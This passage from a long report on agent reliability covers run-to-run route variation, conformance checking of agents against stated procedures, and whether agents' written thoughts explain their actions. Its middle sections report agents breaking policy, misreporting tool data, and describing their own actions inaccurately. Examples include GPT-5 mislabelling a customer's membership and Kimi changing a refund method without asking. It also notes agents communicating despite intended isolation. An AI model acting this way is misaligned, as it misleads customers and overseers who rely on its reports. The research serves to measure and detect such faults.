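A document with all of this would still have large gaps, some of them because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the details. Zhang calls Agent Swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but says that outsiders couldn't reproduce the training from what the company has published. The missing details include the starting weights of the bonuses and the schedule for shrinking them.

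Other gaps would remain even if Moonshot published everything. By the end of training, the reward formula contains only task performance, so a reader who saw just the final version would find no mention of parallel work, although the orchestrator delegates partly because of terms that are no longer there. Even with the full history of the reward, a reader couldn't be sure of the result. The Kimi Team describes serial collapse as a local optimum, a state that training can get stuck in, so two training runs with the same reward could in principle produce very different orchestrators. The reward is also little help in predicting how the orchestrator will handle requests unlike the training tasks. A customer's complaint about a broken lamp isn't a wide search or a batch download, and the shop couldn't tell from the document whether to expect no subagents or twenty.

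Moonshot has released the trained weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone can download what this view calls the real design. But the weights don't fill these gaps. As with the refund agent's model, nobody can tell from reading them whether the orchestrator will start a subagent for the broken lamp. The view is right about what determines the route, but it gives the shop nothing to read in place of the diagram. To find out how the orchestrator would handle its complaints, the shop would have to run it on them in the harness it plans to use and count what happens.

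## How much the route varies between identical runs

Suppose the shop sends its refund agent the same request a hundred times. If 97 runs look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund and email the customer, an engineer could draw those four steps in a line, label it "typical path", and be right about almost every run. If the most common route accounts for only 12 runs, a diagram of it would be wrong about the other 88. The refund gate works in both cases, but a typical-path diagram is only worth drawing in the first. Several groups have measured how much repeated runs differ, mostly on tasks shorter than the ones companies want agents for.

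### Scores for repeated runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, scores the choice of tools and the choice of arguments separately. Tool sequence similarity is the average, over all pairs of runs *i* and *j* of the same task, of

1 − *d*(*s_i*, *s_j*)/max(|*s_i*|, |*s_j*|),

where *s_i* is the sequence of tool names in run *i* and |*s_i*| is its length. The edit distance *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A score of 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order.

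Take three runs of the refund agent:

```
run A    look up, check, refund, email
run B    look up, check, refund, email
run C    look up, refund, email
```

Runs A and B are identical, so that pair scores 1. Turning C into either A or B takes one insertion, and the longer sequence has four steps, so each of those pairs scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.83, which suggests fairly consistent runs even though run C paid out without checking the policy.

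Argument consistency compares the steps that two runs take at the same position. If *F_i* and *F_j* are the sets of argument names and values at that position, the step scores

|*F_i* ∩ *F_j*|/|*F_i* ∪ *F_j*|,

and the overall score is the average over all pairs of runs and all positions that both runs reach. For example, a refund of $50 on order 17 and a refund of $45 on order 17 have one argument in common out of three distinct ones, so they score 1/3.

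A skipped step lowers this score too. At position 2, run A checks the policy and run C issues the refund. At position 3, A issues the refund and C sends the email. Yagubyan treats different tools as having no arguments in common, so both positions score 0. The three runs together score 6/10 = 0.6, even if each tool received the same arguments every time.

Neither score separates a change in the order of steps from a change in the steps themselves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares how often each action occurs, ignoring their sequence. A run that checks the policy before looking up the order would match run A perfectly on that measure, but its sequence similarity with A would be only 0.5, because swapping two neighboring steps takes two edits.

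### Short tasks

Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding Alice's address and emailing her about a meeting, and ran each model on each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was 1.0, the default for most providers.

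Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. On a three-step route, a similarity of 0.87 means that two runs differ by about 0.4 edits on average. A diagram of the typical path would be fairly accurate for these agents, at least for clear requests, where similarity was 0.89. Similarity was 0.79 for deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

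When two runs differed, they first diverged within the first two steps in 60% of cases. Yagubyan suggests that developers could catch most deviations by monitoring only those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could first diverge.

Where route similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. But a hard or vague task could lower both similarity and correctness, so the gap doesn't show that changing the route caused the failures.

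Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tried to separate the two. Four models each answered 200 trivia questions ten times, 8,000 runs in all, in a ReAct loop whose only tools were to search, retrieve a page and finish. Ten runs of one question produced, on average, between 2.3 distinct action sequences (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.2 (Llama 3.1 70B). Accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model, on questions where a model produced at most two sequences, and 41–65% where it produced four or more.

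Mehta then controlled for difficulty, using the average accuracy of all four models on each question. The correlation between the number of routes and accuracy was still −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and it disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude was both consistent and correct on about two-thirds of the questions. Hard questions therefore explain much of the original gap, because they produce both more routes and more mistakes.

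An agent can also take a consistent route and repeatedly get the wrong answer. On 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took at most two routes and its most common answer was marked wrong. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Some were marking errors. Among the hard questions, about 30% of these cases were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes that the agent made in nearly the same way each time. A diagram of the typical path would describe those runs accurately, but readers couldn't tell from the predictable route whether the agent's answers were reliable.

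### Comparing decisions made in the same state

Mehta counts two runs as different routes if they differ by even one step. Suppose the order database times out and the refund agent repeats the lookup before continuing as in run A. This counts as a new route, just as a run that refunds before checking does. Comparing the retried run with run A by position is worse, because only the first step matches, even though both runs do the same things in the same order once the lookup has worked.

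Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, avoid this by comparing what runs do in the same state. A state combines the current situation with what the agent has learned so far. For the shop, it might record whether the agent has the order details, whether the policy allows a refund and whether the refund has gone out. The method merges equivalent states from different runs into one node of a graph. At a node *v*, the score *S_v* is the share of pairs of visiting runs that took the same action, including its arguments. A node that only one run visits scores 0. The score for the whole task is

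*S_G* = Σ_*v* *n_v* *S_v* / (total number of actions in all runs),

where *n_v* is the number of runs that visit the node.

Here is the calculation for runs A, B and C, assuming identical arguments:

| State | Runs that visit | Next actions | *S_v* | *n_v* *S_v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | look up (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Has order | 3 | check (2), refund (1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Has order and approval | 2 | refund (2) | 1 | 2 |
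| Refunded with approval | 2 | email (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Refunded without approval | 1 | email (1) | 0 | 0 |

The total is 8, and the runs contain 11 actions, so the task scores 8/11 = 0.73. The table is more useful than the score because it shows that these runs differ only right after the lookup. An engineer could draw a branch there and a straight line everywhere else.

The result depends on how the engineer defines a state. If the definition ignored the approval once the refund had gone out, the last two rows would merge, all three runs would match on the email, and the score would rise to 9/11 = 0.82. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that merging different states, or failing to merge equivalent ones, may distort the result.

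In one example, from the text game about household chores, the agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten successful runs contained 60 actions, which merged into 11 states and 14 arrows. In five runs the agent first looked around, and in the other five it went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed and the starting state scored 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there on. A diagram with a variable beginning and a fixed ending would describe these runs well, but a count of distinct sequences wouldn't show that.

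Ma and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates tasks that an agent usually completes from tasks it usually fails. They used three benchmarks and three 2026 models, and average run lengths ranged from about 10 to 33 steps. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, their measure averaged 0.811, argument consistency 0.729, tool sequence similarity 0.674 and the number of distinct sequences 0.632.

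In the office tasks, argument consistency didn't predict correctness, and Yagubyan called differences in arguments "benign". In these longer tasks, argument consistency predicted success better, on average, than tool sequence similarity did, which counts against that conclusion. This may be partly because skipped steps also lower the argument score.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer reason to care about arguments. It ran each of 50 clinical tasks on simulated medical records five times with identical inputs. With an eight-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and in all 43 the set of orders varied between runs. In 28 of them the runs recorded different clinical content, such as the code or dose. In 22, the benchmark gave every run the same failing mark, so its score didn't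 reveal the variation. The models tested were small and failed most of the tasks, so these rates are probably a poor guide to better models. But the shop has the same kind of problem if one run refunds $50 and the next refunds $500, because both follow the same arrows in the diagram.

### Runs with several agents

An orchestrator can reach the same point through different agents, which makes step-by-step comparison even less informative. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen et al., 2026) compares such runs by milestones called information nodes, such as "found the exchange rate". The software looks for abrupt changes of subject in the orchestrator's messages, and a language model describes the work on either side of each change. Developers then merge, split or delete the proposed milestones.

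In one case study, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. None of the runs finished the task, which was to rebalance an investment portfolio, and they failed at different milestones. In some, the orchestrator kept sending the web agent to look up prices until a CAPTCHA blocked it. In others, it switched to having an agent write a script to download the data, and those runs got further.

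The same architecture diagram describes all five runs, and so does a list of milestones: read the portfolio, find the prices, write the program. But no single path between the milestones would be typical. These runs cover only one task, chosen by a developer who had helped design InconLens. Yan and colleagues warn that when runs differ greatly, broad milestones hide important details and narrow ones don't recur across runs. In that case, even a diagram of milestones may not be possible.

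### Temperature zero

Identical runs can diverge even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and the same input should in theory always produce the same run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 real software issues from three models in two harnesses, half of them at temperature 0. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first token that differed between two runs was 5 at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. Servers process many requests together, and how they group them can cause small rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one is picked.

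In one example, an agent tried twice at temperature 0 to add a method to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search" and searched a single file, while the other continued "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first run eventually put its change in the wrong place and failed, but the second succeeded.

Runs can differ in wording and still take the same route. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word, though most runs used much the same tools. Mehta also repeated 20 of the trivia questions five times at temperature 0. Claude and Gemini took one route per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 routes and Llama 2.3. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the models they ran on their own machines were exactly reproducible at temperature 0.

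Longer tasks on shared servers are less predictable. *ReFold* (2026), which presents a method for managing an agent's context, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of the seven, the number of solved tasks changed by only one to three between runs. But in each of those six, two to seven tasks were solved only in the first run, and a similar number only in the second. The routes must therefore have differed more than the totals suggest.

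Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at both temperatures. Mehta's four models lost little or no accuracy on the trivia questions at temperature 0.

Even a perfectly repeatable agent may still change its route when a customer words the same request differently.

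### Longer tasks

Small differences accumulate over a long run. Suppose an agent takes the most common next step 95% of the time, each choice is independent, and a run that leaves the typical path never rejoins it. Then 0.95^4 = 81% of four-step runs follow the whole path, but only 0.95^50 = 8% of 50-step runs do. Real runs often rejoin the path, as the saltshaker example shows, so 8% is probably too low. Still, a similarity of 0.87 on three-step office tasks is little help in predicting how much the route of a coding agent that makes 50 tool calls will vary.

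Most of the late-2026 studies of long tasks measure results instead of routes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each of the six agent-model pairings did the task 52 times. The program's score is the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation of this score was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from agents writing different programs. The study doesn't show whether the agents also used their tools in a different order.

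Newer models may vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on ten successive requests for changes to a web application, and runs the whole evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs are very few, and an agent could earn the same grade each time by a different route.

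### A new model in the same loop

Mehta also had the four models attempt 50 software tasks in the same harness, with a shell as its only tool. One diagram, with a box for the model and a box for the shell, describes all four systems.

| Model | Distinct routes in ten runs of a trivia question | Average steps in a software task | Variation in steps between runs (standard deviation/mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
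| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

Runs with Gemini were on average almost eight times as long as runs with GPT-5. On the trivia tasks, by contrast, the models' averages all fell between 4.2 and 5.4 steps. The models ranked in the same order for consistency in both settings, so consistency may be a fairly stable property of a model, but four models are too few to be sure.

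All four have successors. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 coding runs, including some by much newer models. It compared several models on 110 Python tasks in the same generic harness. The average number of actions fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Across four versions of Claude Opus, the average was 47.2 (4.6), 42.8 (4.7), 33.2 (4.8) and 47.6 (Opus 5). A team that upgraded to each Opus version would have seen its average run shrink by almost a third and then return to about its original length, with no change to its architecture diagram.

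The models also read files differently. For 6.9% of its file reads, Opus 4.6 used a command that prints selected lines, while Opus 5 used it for 57.7%. A typical-path diagram with a box labelled "read file" would not show this difference, but the omission is probably harmless.

How much reasoning a developer requests from the model can matter as much as the model version. Raising this setting from medium to its highest level increased GPT-5.5's actions from 24.2 to 43.4. With Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent tried to review its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% at the lowest setting to 66.8% at the highest. Two teams using the same model and harness at these two settings would therefore draw different diagrams, with a final review on the typical path in only one of them.

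Chance could produce some of these differences, so Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of the same configuration into two halves and compared the halves on six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. The halves differed clearly on three or more measures in only 0.8% of splits. Among 60 pairs of systems with different models, the same harness and almost equal success rates, 58 differed on three or more measures.

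A system's average behavior over many tasks is quite stable, even though single runs vary. A developer could reasonably publish how often a particular model searches, edits and runs tests in a particular harness and at a particular reasoning setting. Readers would learn what kind of work to expect, but they couldn't use these rates to predict the agent's next step.

### A measurement that would settle the question

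Researchers can test how predictable an agent's next step is by returning the agent to the same point in a run and letting it continue several times. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, using coding agents that had to find the files relevant to an issue. The next action varied between replays at some points and was effectively fixed at others. Across 499 tasks from 12 software projects, uncertainty about the next action depended mainly on the task and much less on the step. If this holds more widely, a diagram of the typical path could be nearly right for one kind of request and useless for another, even with the same agent.

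The shop could settle the question for its own agent by testing it on several hundred past requests, including long and awkward ones, and running each about 50 times with the model, harness and settings it plans to use. It would need a test copy of its systems so that the runs don't issue real refunds. It would then merge equivalent states, as Ma and colleagues do, and find the most common next step from each, treating refunds with different order numbers or amounts as different steps.

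The decisive figure is how often that step correctly predicts what the agent does on requests that weren't used to draw the diagram. The shop should report this figure separately for each kind of request, along with the share of runs that follow the entire drawn path, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

None of the studies above reports this figure for long tasks in a production harness. If the diagram predicted 95% of next steps on new requests, and runs that left the path usually rejoined it, the shop would have good reason to draw a typical path. If it predicted only half, the original loop drawing would be more accurate, because it doesn't suggest an order the agent seldom follows.

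## Whether runs follow the procedure they were given

Suppose the shop diagrams its procedure as four steps in sequence (look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund, email the customer) and puts the same steps in the agent's instructions. Measures of variation can't show whether runs follow that procedure. A run that skips the policy check is 75% similar to a correct run by edit distance, but it breaks the shop's most important rule. A run that checks the policy before looking up the order is only 50% similar, but it breaks no rule if the shop doesn't mind the order of those two steps.

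### Writing the rule as a formula

Conformance checking is the part of process mining that compares traces with a stated procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes an analyst supplying an event log and a model of the intended process, and software reporting where each trace departs from the model and how well the whole log fits it. Some techniques test a list of rules, while others replay the trace through the model or look for the permitted trace closest to the recorded one. For an agent with 5,461 possible routes, a few rules are usually easier to write than a model of every permitted route.

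Ordinary logic can state that a run contains a refund and a policy check, but it needs some way to refer to time before it can state which came first. Linear temporal logic adds operators for this. One of them is W, or "weak until". The formula φ W ψ is true of a run if φ holds at every step before the first step where ψ holds. If ψ never holds, φ has to hold throughout the run. With ¬ for "not", the rule "no refund until the policy has been checked" becomes

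¬refund W check.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for a company travel rule that forbids an agent to book a trip until it has checked the distance.

Here is the refund formula on a good run and a bad one:

| Step | Good run | Status of the rule | Bad run | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up | Undecided: no refund, no check | look up | Undecided: no refund, no check |
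| 2 | check | Satisfied: no refund came before the check | refund | Broken: refund before any check |
| 3 | refund | Satisfied | email | Broken |
| 4 | email | Satisfied | | |

Once the bad run has issued its refund, no later action can make it satisfy the formula, not even a policy check at step 3. A run that emails a refusal without checking anything satisfies the formula because it never issues a refund.

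The formula is still too weak for a real shop. It allows a refund on one order after a check on another, and it allows a refund that the check ruled out. A better version, for every order *x*, is ¬refund(*x*) W approved(*x*). This is the refund gate's rule, and because a single call can break it, a permission check can enforce it before each call. The rule that the customer gets an email at some point, written F email, is broken only if the run ends without one, so software can check it only when the agent stops or tries to stop.

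A missing arrow in a diagram can also be a rule that two components should not interact. The diagram of IBM's calculator had no arrow from the manager to the math tools, but the manager called them anyway. In a far larger case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

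### Right answers in the wrong order

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a rule language on this kind of logic and used it to test seven models. A rule can require that a call happens, that it comes before another call, that it has particular arguments or that it happens a set number of times. It can also apply to every item in a list, such as every file the agent opened. Each rule has a weight, and a trace's compliance score is

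*C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules)/(weight of all the rules).

A score like this can hide a serious violation. If the shop had ten equally weighted rules and a run broke only the one about the policy check, the run would score 0.9.

The test tasks are deliberately artificial. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, applies one tool to the even numbers and another to the odd ones, and adds up the results with a third. The tools do simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. The tasks follow twelve such patterns at five levels of difficulty and need between 2 and 50 calls. For each task, a program carries out the procedure and records a reference trace. The rules come from that trace and cover the choice of branch, the arguments, the number of calls and their order.

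Each model made 360 runs without enforcement and 360 in which the harness blocked calls that broke a rule:

| Model | Correct answers | Sequence checks passed | Compliance score | Correct answers with blocking | Compliance score with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 84.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 71.1% | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 | 76.7% | 0.891 |
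| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 78.6% | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.789 | 91.1% | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 40.3% | 0.829 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 30.0% | 0.717 |

Elkoussy and Perez don't report how many correct answers came from runs that broke the procedure, but their figures imply a minimum. A sequence check tests whether the trace contains all the reference calls in the reference order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs and passed 15.3% of sequence checks. If each run has one such check, at least 79.1% of its runs reached the right answer without following the sequence, or about five in six of its correct answers. For Qwen3.5-397B, the most accurate model, the minimum is 36.7% of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score but got fewer than half its answers right.

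A second test asked three models to find where a function or class is defined in one of 16 real Python projects, using tools that list folders and read files. The rule required every file and function named in the answer to appear in something the agent had read. With the default instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-31B 48.8%, and all of those correct answers broke the rule. Some may have come from a folder listing, which doesn't count as reading the file. But accuracy across the three models fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, which suggests that the models were often recalling code from their training data. Popular projects also differ in size and complexity, so recall may not explain the whole drop.

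### What blocking and training changed

The blocking in the table is fairly mild. The harness refuses a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but allows the call if the model immediately repeats it. Blocking raised the compliance score of five of the seven models. It also lowered the share of correct answers for five of the seven, by 23 percentage points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's case. Average accuracy still rose by about two points, because Gemma-4-31B gained 40 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 23. Elkoussy and Perez write that blocking helps most models on both compliance and accuracy, but their results contradict this for accuracy.

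Under a stricter version that ended the run after three violations of the same rule, all seven models gave fewer correct answers than without enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts. Models repeated a blocked call in at most about 4% of cases for any type of rule, so such repetition is probably not the main reason enforcement hurts.

One possible remedy is to tell the agent what it may do next. MENTOR blocks a forbidden call and names a permitted one that brings the task closer to completion, such as checking the distance before booking. It also prevents the agent from finishing until every required step is done. Anand and colleagues argue that an agent that receives only refusals may keep attempting blocked calls and never finish. On their three benchmarks, small open models with MENTOR complied better than proprietary models without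 it.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a training reward for a model with four billion parameters. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to the reference trace. The model trained on 300 short examples. On the full set of tasks, its correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On patterns it hadn't trained on, its correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward also included correct answers, the experiment doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed to these gains.

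The one large setback was on a small task with nested loops and only seven test cases, where correct answers fell from 85.7% to 14.3% and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. According to Elkoussy and Perez, the untrained model had scored high on compliance because its very short traces satisfied the loose rules without carrying out the loops. After training, the model attempted the loops and failed.

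### Corrupt success

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for procedure violations in simulated customer service. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark that mostly grades an agent by whether the database ends up in the right state. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails any of six further checks, which the language model GPT-5 applied by reading each transcript.

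They tested three models from 2025, with four attempts at each task:

| Agent | Tasks | Passed the benchmark | Also passed all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
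| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the benchmark's standard but lower once the six checks applied. Even GPT-5 passed everything on all four attempts for only 24% of retail tasks.

The term "corrupt" covers a lot. Cao and colleagues went through all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and sorted the errors:

| What went wrong | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
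|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted against the policy or skipped a required check | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| It misstated the policy | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| It misreported data from a tool | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Its claims about its actions didn't match what it did | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| It ignored the customer's wishes or questions (two of the checks) | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

Many of these errors wouldn't appear in a list of tool calls. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. When the customer's chosen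 refund method failed in the same run, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. A diagram of the required steps could match both runs closely without showing these faults. *CXBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for regulated customer service, scores the outcome and the process separately because different processes can lead to the same final state.

The manual review confirmed 94–95% of the cases GPT-5 flagged. It didn't include the successes GPT-5 passed, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

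### Rules generated from a manual

Before software can check whether a run follows a company's manual, the manual has to be turned into rules, and a language model that does this may leave a rule out. In *MANTRA*, an earlier paper by the group behind MENTOR, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have a model write two descriptions of the same procedure independently. One is a list of checks on the trace, and the other is a small model of the world that states what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then looks for a trace on which the two descriptions disagree.

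In their example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock. The first set of checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify an order. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigned the worker before checking the inventory. The trace passed the checks but violated the other description, which allowed the assignment only after an inventory check. A language model repaired the checks by adding the missing order, and the solver then confirmed that the trace no longer passed. The solver also searches for traces that only one check rejects, since that check may be too strict.

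This method can't catch a mistake that appears in both descriptions, and it covers traces of at most 16 calls. Anand and colleagues read the cases that passed and found no such mistakes. The final benchmark has 285 tasks in six areas, including airline cabin safety and hardware purchasing.

MANTRA ran six models, most of them small, five times per task. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made, 20% involved a forbidden call, and only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. The skipped calls were mostly lookups, such as checking the inventory or retrieving the details of an item. A refund without a policy check would count as a skipped call. These results seem to conflict with AgentLTL, where order was the weakest area for every model, but the tasks differ. AgentLTL's prompts spell out a procedure, and its models usually made the right number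 of calls. MANTRA's agents have to find the relevant rules in a manual of up to 16,644 words.

One retail task also shows that a model can behave consistently without following the procedure. A customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found this out and changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts. A diagram of their typical path would have described every run accurately, including the violation.

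### Bad rules and harmless shortcuts

A broken rule doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong, because the rule may be badly written or the skipped step may be unnecessary. Both happen in these studies. In one τ-bench task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book. The run passed only because no booking was made, since the benchmark would have failed it for any change to the database.

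MANTRA's pipeline generated 703 test cases and kept 285. It discarded most of the rest because the two descriptions still disagreed after five rounds of repair, and Anand and colleagues observed that such deadlocks come mainly from ambiguity in the manual. If the same model can't write two consistent versions of a rule, an agent's violation of one version is weak evidence against the agent. Even in the cases the pipeline kept, some checks were too strict, for example by allowing only one call to a harmless diagnostic tool.

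The reply that violations are harmless shortcuts is strongest for AgentLTL. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations to models making several calls at once instead of one after another. The arithmetic tools always return the same result for the same input, so making the calls together changes nothing unless one call needs another's result. The 79% figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would do something harmful. The reply is much weaker for the corrupt successes, where customers received wrong prices and departure times. Still, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test counts every violation equally, so the 27–78% range combines serious errors with minor ones.

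To check whether a rule is at fault, the shop could show flagged traces to the people responsible for the refund policy, without telling them which rule the software applied. If they accept most of these traces, the rule is too strict. If they disagree with one another, it is ambiguous. The shop could then reword the instruction and run the same requests again. Violations that disappear were probably misunderstandings, while those that persist under wording everyone agrees on suggest that the agent is at fault.

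The shop needs a different test to find out whether a shortcut is harmless. It could prepare pairs of requests that look identical to the agent until the policy check, which allows the refund in one and forbids it in the other. An agent that skips the check has the same information in both cases, so on average it can't decide more than half of them correctly. If the shop can't construct any such pairs, because the order details always determine whether a refund is allowed, the check adds nothing and the shop could drop the rule. The Python questions come close to this test. Answering without reading the file worked about half the time on well-known projects and much less often on obscure ones, so the shortcut was harmless only where the model's memory was right.

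Some rules matter even when breaking them wouldn't change the outcome. For example, a rule requiring the agent to ask before switching a payment method protects the customer's right to refuse, even if the customer would have agreed. To check whether a run followed such a rule, the shop only needs to know whether the agent asked.

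## Whether an agent's written reasons explain its choice of step

Suppose the shop finds a run in which its agent issued a refund without checking the policy. Just before, the model wrote, "The customer is a Gold member, so no policy check is needed." If this is why the model skipped the check, the shop should correct its instructions about Gold members, but the correction will achieve nothing if the model would have skipped the check anyway. Chase's claim that traces record why an agent acted depends on sentences like this one giving the model's actual reason.

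A diagram of the ReAct loop has an arrow from thought to action. The arrow gives the order correctly, since the model writes the thought first. But the same trace could come from either of these:

```
THE THOUGHT SETTLES THE ACTION
context -> thought -> action

THE THOUGHT ONLY ACCOMPANIES IT
context -> tendency inside the model
tendency -> thought
tendency -> action
```

A thought can also influence an action and still leave out something that influenced it more. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by reading the trace, so they have to change something and see whether the action changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026), for example, describes replacing a single reasoning step with one that contradicts it, having the agent regenerate everything after that point, and comparing the answers.

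### Removing and rewriting the thoughts

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tried a cruder test. They deleted the thoughts from ReAct's worked examples, kept the actions and observations, and compared how often PaLM-540B succeeded with each version.

| Task | Actions only | Thoughts and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Checking factual claims | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Household game, best prompt | 45% | 71% |
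| Shopping on a simulated website | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The thoughts made little difference on the trivia questions but a large difference in the household game, where even the worst prompt with thoughts (48%) beat the best one without them. Yao and colleagues noticed that without thoughts the model lost track of the game's state or failed to divide the task into parts. These results show that thoughts help, but not that the content of any particular thought determines the next action.

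In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati used the same household game to test the content of the thoughts. In one version, they moved all the thoughts in the examples to the start. In another, they replaced the thoughts with placebos, stock prompting phrases with no information about the task. They also left the thoughts unchanged but took both examples from a different kind of task, such as examining an object when the model had to put one somewhere.

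| Model | Original thoughts | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

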